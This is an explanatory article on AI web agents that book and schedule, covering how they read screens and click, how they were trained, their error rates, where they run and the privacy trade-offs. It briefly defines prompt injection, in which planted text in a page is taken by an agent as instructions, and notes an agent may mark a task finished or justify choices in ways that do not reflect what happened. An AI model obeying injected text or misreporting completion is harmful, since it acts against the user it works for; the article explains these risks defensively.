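# Web agents that book and schedule: how they work, how reliable they are, and the security risks they carry

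## What a web agent is and how it differs from a chat assistant

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating websites. It clicks, scrolls and types in a browser, choosing each action based on the current page, until it finishes the task or needs something from the user. AI companies offer web agents for errands such as ordering groceries or booking a restaurant.

A chat assistant and a web agent handle the request "book dinner for four on Friday and put it in my calendar" differently. A chat assistant is an AI system that produces text for the user to read and cannot act on websites. It can suggest a few restaurants that might suit a party of four, link to their booking pages and perhaps write a line to paste into the calendar. The user still has to open a page, find a free table, enter the party size and submit the booking. A web agent does these steps itself. It opens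 the restaurant's site or a booking service, sets the date and the number of guests, picks a time and fills in the form. If it works as its makers intend, it then stops for a confirmation, in which it asks the user to approve an action before taking it. Once the user agrees, the agent makes the reservation and adds the event to the calendar.

Chat assistants and web agents can both read the web, but only agents act on websites. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, gained web search in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, so it can look up a restaurant's opening hours as easily as an agent can. OpenAI combined the two in ChatGPT Atlas, a desktop browser it later decided to discontinue, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser*. The browser's sidebar could explain a page, extract details or draft text, but the user had to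 switch to "Agent mode" before ChatGPT would navigate and click, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. Because one product can be both a chat assistant and a web agent, users can't tell from its name alone whether a request will produce a written answer or a booking.

### Three systems

Web agents work on the graphical interface, which OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on one of the systems below, describes as "the buttons, menus, and text fields people see on a computer screen". This lets them do a wide range of jobs. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* argues that developers used to build special tools for each job they wanted an AI model to do, whereas a model that can handle ordinary screens can use existing software. A restaurant does not have to build anything for the agent, although some websites block automated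 browsers.

Many agents view the interface through screenshots. The model pieces these together like a flipbook, in Anthropic's comparison, and can miss a notification that appears and disappears between two of them. A model trained to work from screenshots and use a cursor and keyboard is called a computer-use model, and a web agent may be built on one. Three such systems appeared within about three months of each other, in quite different forms.

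Claude computer use came first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it on 22 October 2024 as a public test version for developers, who reach the model through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) described the arrangement as "You provide the computer". The developer's program sends Claude the task and a screenshot, Claude returns a command such as a click at a certain point, and the developer's machine carries it out. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature experimental, "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and told developers to start with low-risk tasks. Developers still supply the computer, according to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, though Anthropic now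 also sells Claude to ordinary users with a browser built into its desktop app.

OpenAI released Operator as a consumer product on 23 January 2025, to American subscribers of its $200-a-month Pro plan (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Operator*). Users typed a request on a web page, and Operator worked in its own browser on a remote machine, so they had no computer to set up. They could watch it work and take over at any point. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) names OpenTable, Priceline and Uber among the companies it worked with, which shows that booking was central to the plan. OpenAI has since replaced Operator, first with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and then with ChatGPT Work, to which OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users.

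UI-TARS is a family of models with no hosted service attached. Researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published it in January 2025 with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine its output. Anyone can download open weights and run the model on their own machines. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two main sizes, with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. Both take only screenshots as input and return mouse and keyboard actions. The paper's opening demonstration is a search for flights. ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's research arm, openly released version 1.5 in April 2025.

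These differences in form determine who supplies the machine and who monitors the agent. OpenAI supplied Operator's browser and ran a second model that could pause a task if something looked suspicious. A developer using Claude's interface has to provide the machine and decide what is on it. Someone who downloads UI-TARS and builds an agent on it has to supply both the machine and any monitoring beyond what the model learned in training. Anyone judging an AI agent for a booking task therefore needs to know how it is hosted and monitored, as well as which model it uses.

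At launch, OpenAI and Anthropic each demonstrated half of the dinner request. OpenAI's presenter asked Operator for a table for two at Beretta, a San Francisco restaurant, at 7 pm. According to the travel news site Skift, Operator searched OpenTable, found that the nearest free time was 7:45, and asked whether to book it. In Anthropic's video, New Atlas reported, a researcher asked Claude to plan a sunrise hike near the Golden Gate Bridge and make a calendar entry for when she should leave home. The companies chose which runs to show, so the videos are weak evidence of how often the same requests would succeed. OpenAI listed "managing calendars" among the tasks Operator had trouble with.

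### What separates an agent from a script

Software that clicks through forms predates web agents. Qin and colleagues begin their history with robotic process automation, in which a program matches an instruction to rules that people wrote in advance. Such a program suits repetitive jobs in an unchanging environment. It cannot learn from what happens on the screen, and a person has to step in whenever the workflow changes. This is a serious limit for dinner reservations, because restaurants use different booking pages and can redesign them at any time.

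A web agent does not need a script for each site. Its model chooses each step based on the current page and can often recover when something unexpected appears. However, the same request may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that the model behind Operator created a shopping list in the task manager Todoist in 10 out of 10 attempts, but found a townhouse on the property site Redfin that met a list of requirements in only 3 out of 10. These samples are small and the model is now old, but a single success is still weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a script.

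### How an agent gets into an account

Many restaurants will take a booking from anyone who leaves a name and phone number. A calendar is private, so the second half of the dinner request requires access to an account. An agent can get that access in two ways.

One is a logged-in session, in which a website treats whoever controls the browser as the account holder. After someone signs in, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser and accepts it in place of the password until the session expires. If an agent controls the browser during that time, the site has no particular reason to treat the agent's clicks differently from the user's. The agent in ChatGPT Work, for example, can use a cloud browser, which runs on the provider's servers. When the agent reaches a sign-in page, it pauses, and the user enters a password in a separate form whose contents the model does not see.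 The agent then resumes in the signed-in session, which stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT can also fill out a form on a site where the user has already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*.

Hiding the password from the model is a sensible precaution because it keeps the password from leaking through the model. But it does little to limit what the agent can do while logged in, since cancelling a reservation or deleting a calendar event usually takes only an open session.

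An agent can also use a connector, a direct software link to a service such as a calendar, to read and change data without operating a web page. OpenAI calls its connectors apps or plugins and advises users to prefer one where it supports the task directly. That leaves the browser for tasks that connectors don't directly support. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, which describes the browser in Claude's desktop app, lists using a web portal "that has no connector" as one of the browser's uses.

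The dinner request might well use both, with the agent booking the table through the restaurant's website and adding the event through a calendar connector. The method affects what can go wrong. On a web page, the agent has to find and click the right date in a grid. Through a connector, it sends the date and time as data, so it cannot misclick, although it can still send the wrong date. Connectors also make the distinction between agents and chat assistants less clear, because a chat product that can write to a calendar through one can act without opening a browser.

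Either kind of access increases the harm that prompt injection can do. In this attack, someone places text or images in content the agent reads, and the agent mistakes them for instructions.

### The two compared

| | Chat assistant | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The user's messages and files, and web pages it finds by search | The same, plus the pages it opens while working, including pages inside the user's accounts |
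| What it can change | Nothing outside the conversation | Bookings, orders, emails, calendar events, account settings |
| Whose authority it uses | None: the user decides whether to act on the text | The user's, through logged-in sessions and connectors |
| Whether an error can be undone | Yes, as long as the user has not acted on it | Sometimes: it depends on the action and on the other party's terms |

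The last row matters most to someone deciding whether to hand over a task, and there is some evidence on it. Before releasing Operator, OpenAI switched off the safeguards and gave its model 100 requests like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, 8 of which the user could have reversed within a few minutes. OpenAI judged the other 5 to be to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two cases of labels stripped from emails in bulk, a wrong item in a food order, and a reminder to take medication set for the wrong date.

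These figures come from the company's own test of an early model, so 13 per cent is not a reliable estimate of an agent's error rate in 2026. The kinds of error are more informative than the count. All five were ordinary mistakes of the sort a chat assistant also makes, and they became harmful because the system could act on them.

OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask the user for confirmation, which OpenAI estimated cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90 per cent. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for approval in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. OpenAI says ChatGPT Work also asks before it confirms a booking or makes a payment.

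A confirmation also depends on the user noticing what is wrong. Suppose the user asks for a table on Friday, meaning this week, and the agent takes it to mean the following week. If a chat assistant makes this mistake, it gives the user the wrong date, and the user may catch it when they make the booking themselves. A web agent asks "Shall I book a table for four on Friday at 7:45?", and the user says yes because the question doesn't specify which Friday. The restaurant then holds a table for the wrong night, and checking the calendar won't reveal the mistake because the agent copied the same date into it.

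## How an agent reads a page and acts on it

A web agent works in a cycle. Its model receives the current state of the page, writes a short piece of reasoning, and outputs an action. A program around the model, which developers call a harness, performs every action in the browser and sends back the updated page.

### One cycle

Suppose the agent handling the dinner request has opened a restaurant's booking page and clicked on the date field, which brings up a calendar for October 2026. The harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's input. The model writes a thought, perhaps that the calendar shows October and the user wants Friday the 9th, and then outputs a command to click on the 9. The harness moves the cursor, clicks, and takes a new screenshot.

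If the page now shows the 9 highlighted and a list of times, the model can move on to choosing a time. If the 16 is highlighted instead, the model has a chance to notice the mistake and click again. The agent has no other way to know whether a click worked, so if it skips this check, it will carry a wrong date through the rest of the form.

Qin and colleagues write the cycle as a formula. At step n, UI-TARS predicts a thought tₙ and an action aₙ with the probability

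P(tₙ, aₙ | instruction, t₁, a₁, …, (oₙ₋ᵢ, tₙ₋ᵢ, aₙ₋ᵢ) for i = 1 to N, oₙ)

Everything to the right of the bar is input. The letter o stands for an observation, which for UI-TARS is always a screenshot. So the model receives the user's instruction, the current screenshot, and all its earlier thoughts and actions, but only the last N earlier screenshots. Qin and colleagues set N to 5 in their tests.

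### What the agent forgets

UI-TARS limits how many screenshots it keeps because a model can take in only so much at once. Qin and colleagues give 32,000 tokens as a typical maximum, a token being a small chunk of text or image. A screenshot uses far more tokens than a sentence of reasoning, so UI-TARS drops screenshots beyond the limit but keeps the reasoning.

At step 12, UI-TARS still has the screenshots from steps 7 to 12. Anything that appeared only in steps 1 to 6 is lost unless the model wrote it down at the time. Suppose that in step 3 the agent noted "table free at 7:30" from a restaurant's page but left out the charge for late cancellation. By step 12 the charge is gone from the model's input. The agent can go back to the page, but nothing in its notes would prompt it to. Misreadings also persist. If the thought in step 3 gave the time as 7:30 when the page had 8:30, the wrong time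 stays in the notes after the screenshot showing the right time is gone.

ByteDance's successor model, UI-TARS-2, keeps the most recent steps in full and replaces older ones with summaries of what the agent intended and what happened (*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, 2025). This lets the model keep track of much longer tasks, but it loses a detail such as the cancellation charge if the summary leaves it out.

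### The actions a model can choose

The model can act on the browser only by choosing from an action space, a fixed list of permitted actions. UI-TARS has one list for all devices, with a few additions for desktops and phones.

| Where | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| All devices | Click(x, y) | Clicks at a point |
| | Drag(x1, y1, x2, y2) | Drags from one point to another |
| | Scroll(x, y, direction) | Scrolls at a point |
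| | Type(content) | Types text |
| | Wait() | Pauses briefly |
| | Finished() | Marks the task as complete |
| | CallUser() | Asks the user to step in |
| Desktop only | Hotkey(key) | Presses a keyboard shortcut |
| | LeftDouble(x, y) | Double-clicks |
| | RightSingle(x, y) | Right-clicks |
| Phone only | LongPress(x, y) | Presses and holds |
| | PressBack(), PressHome(), PressEnter() | Press the matching button |

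The agent uses CallUser when it can't or shouldn't continue alone, and Qin and colleagues give logins and authentication as examples. The list has no separate action for approving a purchase or a booking. A developer who wants a confirmation before the agent presses "Reserve" has to get the model to use CallUser at that point or build the pause into the harness.

The Finished action records the model's assessment that the task is complete, but the restaurant may have no reservation. OpenAI's computer tool, the equivalent list of actions for its own models, has no Finished action. The cycle there ends when the model stops requesting actions, and OpenAI tells developers to verify the result in the application at that point.

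### From a screenshot to a click

Before it can click on a date, the model has to match a description such as "the 9 in the October calendar" to a position on the screen, a task researchers call grounding. To train UI-TARS to do this, Qin and colleagues took the rectangle around each element in a screenshot, averaged the corners to find its centre, and expressed the centre's coordinates as fractions of the screen's width and height. UI-TARS learned to produce these two fractions from a screenshot and a description of the element.

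In this example, which uses invented measurements, the screenshot is 1,280 pixels wide and 800 high. The square for the dinner date, 9 October, runs from 748 to 788 pixels from the left edge and from 340 to 380 pixels from the top.

- The centre is ((748 + 788) / 2, (340 + 380) / 2) = (768, 360).
- As fractions of the screen, this is (768 / 1,280, 360 / 800) = (0.60, 0.45).
- The model should therefore output Click(0.60, 0.45).
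- The harness multiplies the fractions by the size of the actual screen. Here that gives (768, 360) again. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,200 pixels with the same layout scaled up, it gives (1,152, 540).

The square is 40 pixels high, so a click that lands more than 20 pixels too low hits the square below, which is the same weekday one week later. An error of just over 0.025 in the vertical coordinate can therefore make the agent book the wrong Friday.

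Other models give positions in pixels. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model requests a left click at x = 405 and y = 157 to select a search box, followed by the text to type. If the harness shrinks the screenshot before sending it, it must scale the model's coordinates back up before clicking. For example, if it halves the width and height of a 2,560 by 1,600 pixel screenshot, it must convert the model's answer of (768, 360) to (1,536, 720). Without this conversion, the agent can miss a button that the model located correctly. Anthropic's 2024 advice, quoted by Willison, was to avoid the problem by keeping screenshots to about 1,280 by 800 pixels.

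Anthropic also gave Claude written instructions for using the mouse, which Willison reproduces. Claude was to check a screenshot for an element's coordinates before moving the cursor, click in the centre of the element, and take more screenshots if a program was slow to respond.

Agents locate small icons less reliably than text. Qin and colleagues point out that an icon may measure 10 by 10 pixels on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen. On a difficult test built from professional desktop software, their largest model located 50.9 per cent of text elements but only 17.5 per cent of icons. Booking pages are simpler than engineering software, and newer models do better. But the control that moves a calendar to the next month is often a small unlabelled arrow, which an agent is more likely to miss than a button marked "Reserve".

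### Screenshots or page text

An agent can also work from a page's accessibility tree, a text description of the page's elements. These trees are made for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. For the date picker, the tree might list a button labeled "Friday, 9 October 2026". The model picks that button by name and the harness presses it, so the model can't get the coordinates wrong.

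OpenAI offers developers both methods in its current guide. One set of tools sends screenshots and accepts mouse and keyboard actions. The other sends page text with a list of elements, each with a role, a label and a reference. In OpenAI's example of the text method, the model fills in a visitor badge. Its list includes a text box labelled "Name" and a button labelled "Create badge", and the model types into the box and clicks the button.

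The text method's weakness is that it depends on how well the site's developers described their page. If they greyed out the fully booked days but didn't mark them as unavailable in the code, the tree shows an ordinary button for a day nobody can book. A seating plan drawn as a single picture may appear in the tree as one image with no label. A screenshot would show both the greyed-out days and the seats.

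Screenshots also omit information, including the choices inside a closed menu and anything further down the page, such as cancellation terms. The model has to read words and numbers from the image and can misread them, whereas page text gives it the exact characters.

Qin and colleagues argue for using screenshots alone, because text descriptions differ between platforms, run long, and often require permission to read a system's underlying data. The permission problem matters for desktop programs, but much less for a browser, where a harness can usually read the page's code. They were also presenting a screenshot-only model, so they had an interest in the conclusion. Their own survey of the field includes several systems that use text and screenshots together, and their training also relied on page structure. Software extracted each element's type, text and position to supply the correct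 answers for the grounding exercises.

Page text is probably the safer input for an ordinary booking form, because the exact date and time matter more than how the page looks. But the agent needs an image of the seat map to choose a seat on a plane.

### How the first models learned to operate a screen

Anthropic described its training in a few paragraphs of a blog post and OpenAI in a short section of its safety report on Operator, while ByteDance published most of its method for UI-TARS. The extra detail doesn't mean that UI-TARS's training was more elaborate.

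Anthropic focused on teaching Claude to count pixels so that it could work out how far to move the cursor horizontally and vertically. The company found that a model without this skill struggled to give mouse commands. It trained Claude on just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and the skill carried over to other software faster than it expected. For safety reasons, Claude had no internet access during this training, so the first version of Claude computer use had not practised on live booking sites. It had to combine what it had learned from the simple programs with its existing general knowledge of websites. It also couldn't yet drag or zoom, which some price sliders and maps require.

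OpenAI used supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct examples, to teach its Computer-Using Agent to read screens and click accurately. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward, to teach the agent to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events. According to OpenAI, the training data included public datasets, web crawls and demonstrations by people who carried out tasks on a computer.

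ByteDance and Tsinghua built UI-TARS by further training Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes text and images, on about 50 billion tokens. Part of this material trained the model to read interfaces by having it describe single elements and whole screens. It also had to compare consecutive screenshots and identify what had changed and whether a click or keystroke had occurred. An agent needs this skill to tell whether its own click worked.

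Training an agent to complete tasks required action traces, recordings of someone working through a task screen by screen, and these were scarce. The public collections that Qin and colleagues gathered held about 145,000 traces from phones, 6,400 from the web and none from desktop computers, so they had annotators record more on PCs.

The recordings showed what people did but not why, so the researchers gave another model each recorded action and asked it to write the thought that led there. But a model that already knows the action can write a plausible justification that has nothing to do with how anyone would choose it. So they also had an early version of UI-TARS produce several thoughts and actions without seeing the correct action, and kept a thought only if it led to that action. Users who read an agent's reasoning to check its work face a similar problem, because a sensible explanation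 for choosing a table doesn't prove that the agent chose it for that reason.

### Learning from mistakes

People who record demonstrations usually do the task correctly, so a model trained only on those recordings gets few examples of recovering from an error. Qin and colleagues describe agents that repeatedly click a button that doesn't respond. To give UI-TARS mistakes to learn from, they had it attempt tasks on hundreds of virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). They removed bad attempts using simple rules, a scoring model and human reviewers, trained the model on the rest, and used the improved model to produce the next batch.

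Annotators also turned errors into two kinds of paired example. If the agent clicks on 16 October when the task calls for the 9th, one pair contrasts this click with the correct click on the same screenshot. The other pair starts a step later, with the 16th already selected. The preferred response is then to recognise the mistake and select the 9th, and the rejected response is whatever the agent did next. The second kind is closer to what a user needs, since agents will sometimes click wrongly and have to correct the mistake.

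The researchers used these pairs in a method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises the quantity

L = −E[log σ(β log(π(a′|s) / π₀(a′|s)) − β log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)))]

In this formula, s is the situation, a the mistaken action and a′ the correction. π(a|s) is the probability that the model in training assigns to an action, and π₀ is the same for the model before this stage. E averages over all the pairs, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to π₀. L falls as the probability of the correction rises relative to that of the mistake. Ordinary supervised learning would use only the correction.

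### UI-TARS-2 and practice on whole tasks

Both kinds of pair teach the model about single steps. UI-TARS-2 added multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model works through a whole task and receives a reward that depends mainly on the outcome. If a booking fails after 20 actions, it is hard to tell from the result alone that the fourth click was wrong. ByteDance used an established algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, in which a second network estimates at each step how well the attempt is going. Training then makes an action more likely if things turned out better than estimated, and limits how far any one update can change the model. Early on, the estimates often moved in the opposite direction to the actual rewards, so the team trained the second network separately before using it.

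The practice tasks included web research questions with known answers, browser games, and general tasks on 690 websites. For the general tasks, ByteDance excluded sites that required a login, so these tasks gave the model no practice inside a user's account, where calendar work happens.

General website tasks are also harder to grade automatically than games, because a program can't easily check whether an agent found a suitable hotel on an arbitrary site. ByteDance had UI-TARS-2 judge its own attempts, using the full text of its thoughts and actions and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts that people had also labelled, the judge achieved an F1 score of 83.8 out of 100. F1 drops when the judge passes failed attempts or rejects successful ones. The judge had a relatively high rate of false positives, which are failed attempts that it passed.

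The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* argues that such a judge is good enough for training, because even a failed attempt contains many correct steps that deserve the reward. This is plausible, and reinforcement learning did raise the model's success rate on one set of web tasks from 83.7 to 88.2 per cent. But a judge that is useful on average over thousands of attempts can still be wrong about a single booking, so a user is safer checking for the restaurant's confirmation email than relying on the agent's verdict on its own work.

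Reinforcement learning also led the model to take fewer steps on general website tasks and write less reasoning at each step. ByteDance suggests that once the model could predict the right click, it could earn its reward directly and needed less reasoning.

Other changes make it hard to say how much of the progress since the first UI-TARS came from this method. UI-TARS-2 started from a different and much larger base model, ByteDance's Seed-1.6. It also learned from better records of human reasoning. Annotators spoke their thoughts aloud while they worked, after a trial showed that adding the reasoning afterwards was nearly impossible. They also supervised the model live, accepting or replacing each action it proposed.

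### Where the design fails

Reading text from a picture works well for ordinary words, because a model can guess a blurred letter from its neighbours, but it can't do this with random strings. In one of OpenAI's tests before the release of Operator, the model had to find a virus's genetic sequence in an online archive and report its first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all 10 attempts but never gave the right letters. It made similar errors with the long codes that identify Bitcoin wallets and software accounts. It could have copied and pasted these codes, but it almost always read them from the screen and typed them out.

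OpenAI knew of this weakness. A sample prompt it published for another test advised the model to copy and paste if it was worried about typos. Booking references are also random strings, although much shorter, so anyone who asks an agent to put one in a calendar entry should compare it with the original.

The longer each cycle takes, the more easily an agent misses a brief notification between two screenshots. UI-TARS-2 averaged 4 seconds per cycle, or 2.5 in a compressed version of the model. A three-second notice that "this table is no longer available" could appear and vanish between screenshots. The agent would then see an unchanged form and might press the button again.

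An agent may click the wrong thing because the model misjudges a position, as in the calendar example, or chooses the wrong control. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations for the launch of computer use, Claude clicked on something that stopped a long screen recording, and the footage was lost. The page may also move after the screenshot, for instance when an advertisement loads and pushes the buttons down. To prevent this kind of wrong click, OpenAI's sample code checks immediately before clicking that the intended control is still under the cursor. The check adds little overhead and works regardless of how good the model is.

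Unfamiliar controls cause slower failures. OpenAI asked its early model to find a London concert hall for a particular day on the site Tagvenue. The model succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt spelled out the hours and told it to look in the filters section, and in 3 of 10 when the prompt did neither. Ten attempts per prompt is a small sample, but the large gap suggests that naming the relevant filter or menu in the prompt helps. When the same model made errors in a text editor, it sometimes spent the rest of its time trying to fix them.

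The errors described here come from models from October 2024 and January 2025, and the UI-TARS-2 timings date from September 2025, so the figures are out of date. The same causes still affect any agent that relies on periodic screenshots.

### Models that write code as well as click

Newer OpenAI models can avoid some of these problems by writing code. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 as its first general-purpose model with built-in computer use, able to issue mouse and keyboard commands from screenshots and to write programs that control a browser. According to OpenAI's *Computer use*, the company trained GPT-5.4 to switch between these methods and planned to do the same for later models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's developer guide recommends code and keeps the list of clicks and keystrokes as an alternative.

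With this method, the model writes a short script for the page in front of it. The harness runs the script and returns the output, which can include text and screenshots. For the dinner request, a script could open the calendar, select the button labelled 9 October, and return every free time as text. Doing this with clicks alone might take half a dozen cycles. The script also copies a booking reference character by character, so the model cannot misread it. Unlike the fixed scripts of robotic process automation, this code is written anew for each page, and the model can revise it if it fails.

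Similarly, ByteDance gave UI-TARS-2 access to a command line and other software tools in 2025. On a set of hard web research questions in English, the model answered 7.0 per cent with the screen alone and 29.6 per cent with the tools. Searching through a lot of text helps answer those questions, so the gain would probably be smaller on a booking form.

Code shares the weaknesses of page text, since a script that looks for a label fails if the label is missing or misleading. It also lets the agent do more before it looks at the page again. A single script can fill in and submit a form, so a booking with the wrong date can reach the restaurant before the model sees another screenshot. OpenAI advises developers to have the model check the screen after each short group of actions, and to require approval before it makes changes. In the booking demonstration that accompanies OpenAI's guide, the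 agent fills in a made-up reservation and waits for approval before submitting it. The program then checks the saved details and the confirmation.

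## Choosing where the agent runs and what it can reach

A booking agent can run on a company's server, in the browser where the user already reads their email, or anywhere on the user's computer. The location determines which accounts and files a mistake can affect, who receives copies of the pages the agent views, and sometimes whether a restaurant's website blocks it. Most products fit one of four arrangements.

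| Arrangement | Accounts and files within reach | Who receives the page content | Can the user watch? | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud browser | Sites the user has signed in to there, but no files on the user's computer unless they upload them | The provider, which runs both the browser and the model | Through progress updates, or by taking over | Long or repeated tasks that need few accounts |
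| Agent in the user's own browser | Potentially every site where that browser is signed in | The provider, for the pages the agent works on | Yes, on the same page | Short tasks that need an existing login |
| Control of the whole desktop | Any program or file the user lets it open | The provider, for whatever the screenshots include | Yes, though it may work in the background | Programs with no website or connector |
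| Open-weight model run by the user | Whatever is on the machine the user gives it | No outside company, if the model runs on the user's hardware | Yes | Confidential material, for people able to maintain the software |

The arrangements overlap. Someone who runs UI-TARS at home can let it control a single browser or the whole desktop. OpenAI sells a cloud browser, a Chrome extension and desktop control, all under the name ChatGPT.

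### Cloud browsers

According to OpenAI, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work has its own cookies and doesn't use the open tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins of the user's personal browser. An agent using this browser to book dinner can search for a table as any visitor could, but if the booking service requires an account, the user has to sign in separately.

This separation limits the damage an agent can do. If it goes wrong on a restaurant's page, it can't reach the user's bank account unless the user has also signed in to the bank in the cloud browser. But sessions persist between tasks, so the agent tends to gain access to more accounts over time. Users can sign the agent out of a site by clearing that site's cookies in the settings. An agent with an email connector can read messages even if the cloud browser has never opened the email site.

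By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website. The user can instead have it review addresses itself and ask only about those that seem unsafe. The user can also allow every site, but OpenAI advises against this. A booking on an allowed site still requires separate confirmation. Before the agent presents a sign-in form, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, an attempt to steal a password with a fake page.

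A cloud browser keeps working after the user closes their laptop, which makes it useful for tasks that involve waiting. One of OpenAI's examples is finding an appointment at an American motor vehicle office and preparing the booking for approval. But the agent still stops for that approval, so if it finds a restaurant table freed by a cancellation at midnight while the user is asleep, somebody else may have taken it by morning.

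The user can follow progress in the conversation and take over the browser from a phone or computer. This is less direct than watching a page on their own screen, and it provides no oversight while the user is asleep.

Because the provider runs the browser, it handles the content of every page the agent opens. OpenAI was most specific about this for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product. Screenshots stayed in the chat history until the user deleted the chat, and OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days. A limited number of staff and contractors could view the content to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user opted out, improve the models. Under such rules, an agent that opens a calendar to check Friday evening may leave a screenshot of the whole week's appointments in the chat history. For the current cloud browser, OpenAI refers users to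 their general data settings.

Some websites block cloud browsers. OpenAI warns that a site may block ChatGPT even if the site works normally in the user's own browser, and that this is the site's decision. For a booking, such a block can determine where the agent has to run, regardless of which option is more private or convenient.

Google introduced Project Mariner, a research prototype of a web agent, as a Chrome extension in December 2024. In May 2025 it moved Mariner to virtual machines in the cloud, where the agent could work on several tasks at once without occupying the user's browser, and offered it to American subscribers of its most expensive AI plan.

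### An agent in the user's own browser

An extension can use the accounts the user is already signed in to. OpenAI's Chrome extension works with the user's existing profile, including its cookies, signed-in sessions, open tabs and other extensions, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. For the dinner request, the agent can use the user's OpenTable account and calendar without signing in.

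The agent may also use the wrong account. Many people are signed in to a work and a personal Google account in the same browser, and an agent that doesn't check which one is active can put a private dinner on a calendar that colleagues can see. OpenAI tells users to review the active account before letting ChatGPT continue.

The ChatGPT desktop app also has a built-in browser, which runs on the user's computer but keeps its own cookies and history. The user and the agent see the same page, and the user can attach a comment to an element on it, for example to point out the right date. OpenAI recommends this browser for public pages and the extension for tasks that need an existing session.

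ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome when the extension can use an already open session. Switching saves the user from logging in again, but it moves the task to a browser that may be signed in to their email and bank accounts. The agent still has to ask before using a new site, unless the user has allowed that site or chosen a looser setting. A user who only wants a table at a restaurant that takes bookings without an account gains nothing by switching.

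Each of OpenAI's three browser options keeps its own record of where the user is signed in. Signing out of a site in Chrome doesn't necessarily end a session in the cloud browser or the built-in one, so a user who wants to withdraw an agent's access has to check each browser they have used.

Other companies have put agents in browsers in different ways:

- **Anthropic** began testing a Claude extension for Chrome in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, and opened it to all paying users that December. Claude's desktop app also has its own browser, as described earlier.
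- **Google** added auto browse to Chrome itself in January 2026. At launch it was available only in the United States, to subscribers of Google AI Pro at $19.99 a month or AI Ultra at $249.99. With the user's permission, it could sign in to sites with passwords saved in Chrome.
- **Perplexity**, an AI search company, built a whole browser, Comet. It launched in July 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month and became free to everyone that October.

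A whole browser requires more of the user than an extension does, because they have to move their browsing into it. When OpenAI launched its browser, Atlas, it invited users to import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history. Importing these made the browser convenient, but it also put the passwords for most of a person's online accounts in the same browser as the agent.

### Control of the whole desktop

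An agent that controls the desktop can work outside the browser. OpenAI's Computer Use feature lets ChatGPT click, type and move files across the user's programs while it works in the background, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Users can also include the feature in scheduled tasks. The desktop app that includes Computer Use runs on macOS and Windows, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*.

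Anthropic's equivalent is Cowork, an agent in Claude's desktop app, released as a test version in January 2026. It initially worked with files in folders the user selected. In March 2026, Anthropic added a test feature that let Claude operate the mouse and keyboard in other programs, for paying users on Macs.

The dinner request rarely needs this much access, but it might if the user keeps their calendar in an old desktop program that has neither a website nor a connector. The agent then has to read the screen through screenshots, which may also include an open contract or a message that pops up from a friend who hasn't agreed to send anything to an AI company. Closing other programs first, or giving the agent a separate user account on the computer, reduces what it can see.

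Users can in principle watch the agent work, because everything happens on their own machine. But the feature is designed to run in the background, so they may be doing something else and not notice a wrongly moved file until they next need it.

ByteDance took the same idea to phones in December 2025, when it released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on the Nubia M153, a 3,499-yuan handset made by the Chinese company ZTE. The assistant could read the screen and tap through other companies' apps, for example to compare a product's price across several shopping apps and order it from the cheapest.

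Within days, users reported that WeChat, the messaging and payment app owned by ByteDance's rival Tencent, had logged them out or blocked them from signing in while the assistant was operating it. Users of Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay reported similar problems. ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, then restricted its use in banking and payment apps and in some games.

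The apps had a security reason to refuse the assistant, since software that taps through a payment app looks much like fraud. They also had a commercial reason, since an assistant that compares prices across shops makes it easier for each shop's customers to buy elsewhere. We can't tell from this episode how much each reason mattered. Either way, WeChat could refuse the assistant even though ZTE had given it deep access to the phone and the owner had agreed to its use.

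### An open-weight model on the user's own machine

Users who run the model on their own hardware can keep every screenshot there. ByteDance offers a free program, UI-TARS Desktop, that connects a UI-TARS model to the mouse, keyboard and browser of a Windows or Mac computer.

Hardware is the first obstacle. Computers commonly store each of a model's weights in two bytes, so the smaller UI-TARS model, with 7 billion weights, takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good gaming graphics card. The larger model has 72 billion weights and takes up about 144 gigabytes, which requires several data-centre graphics cards. Compressed versions need less memory but lose some accuracy.

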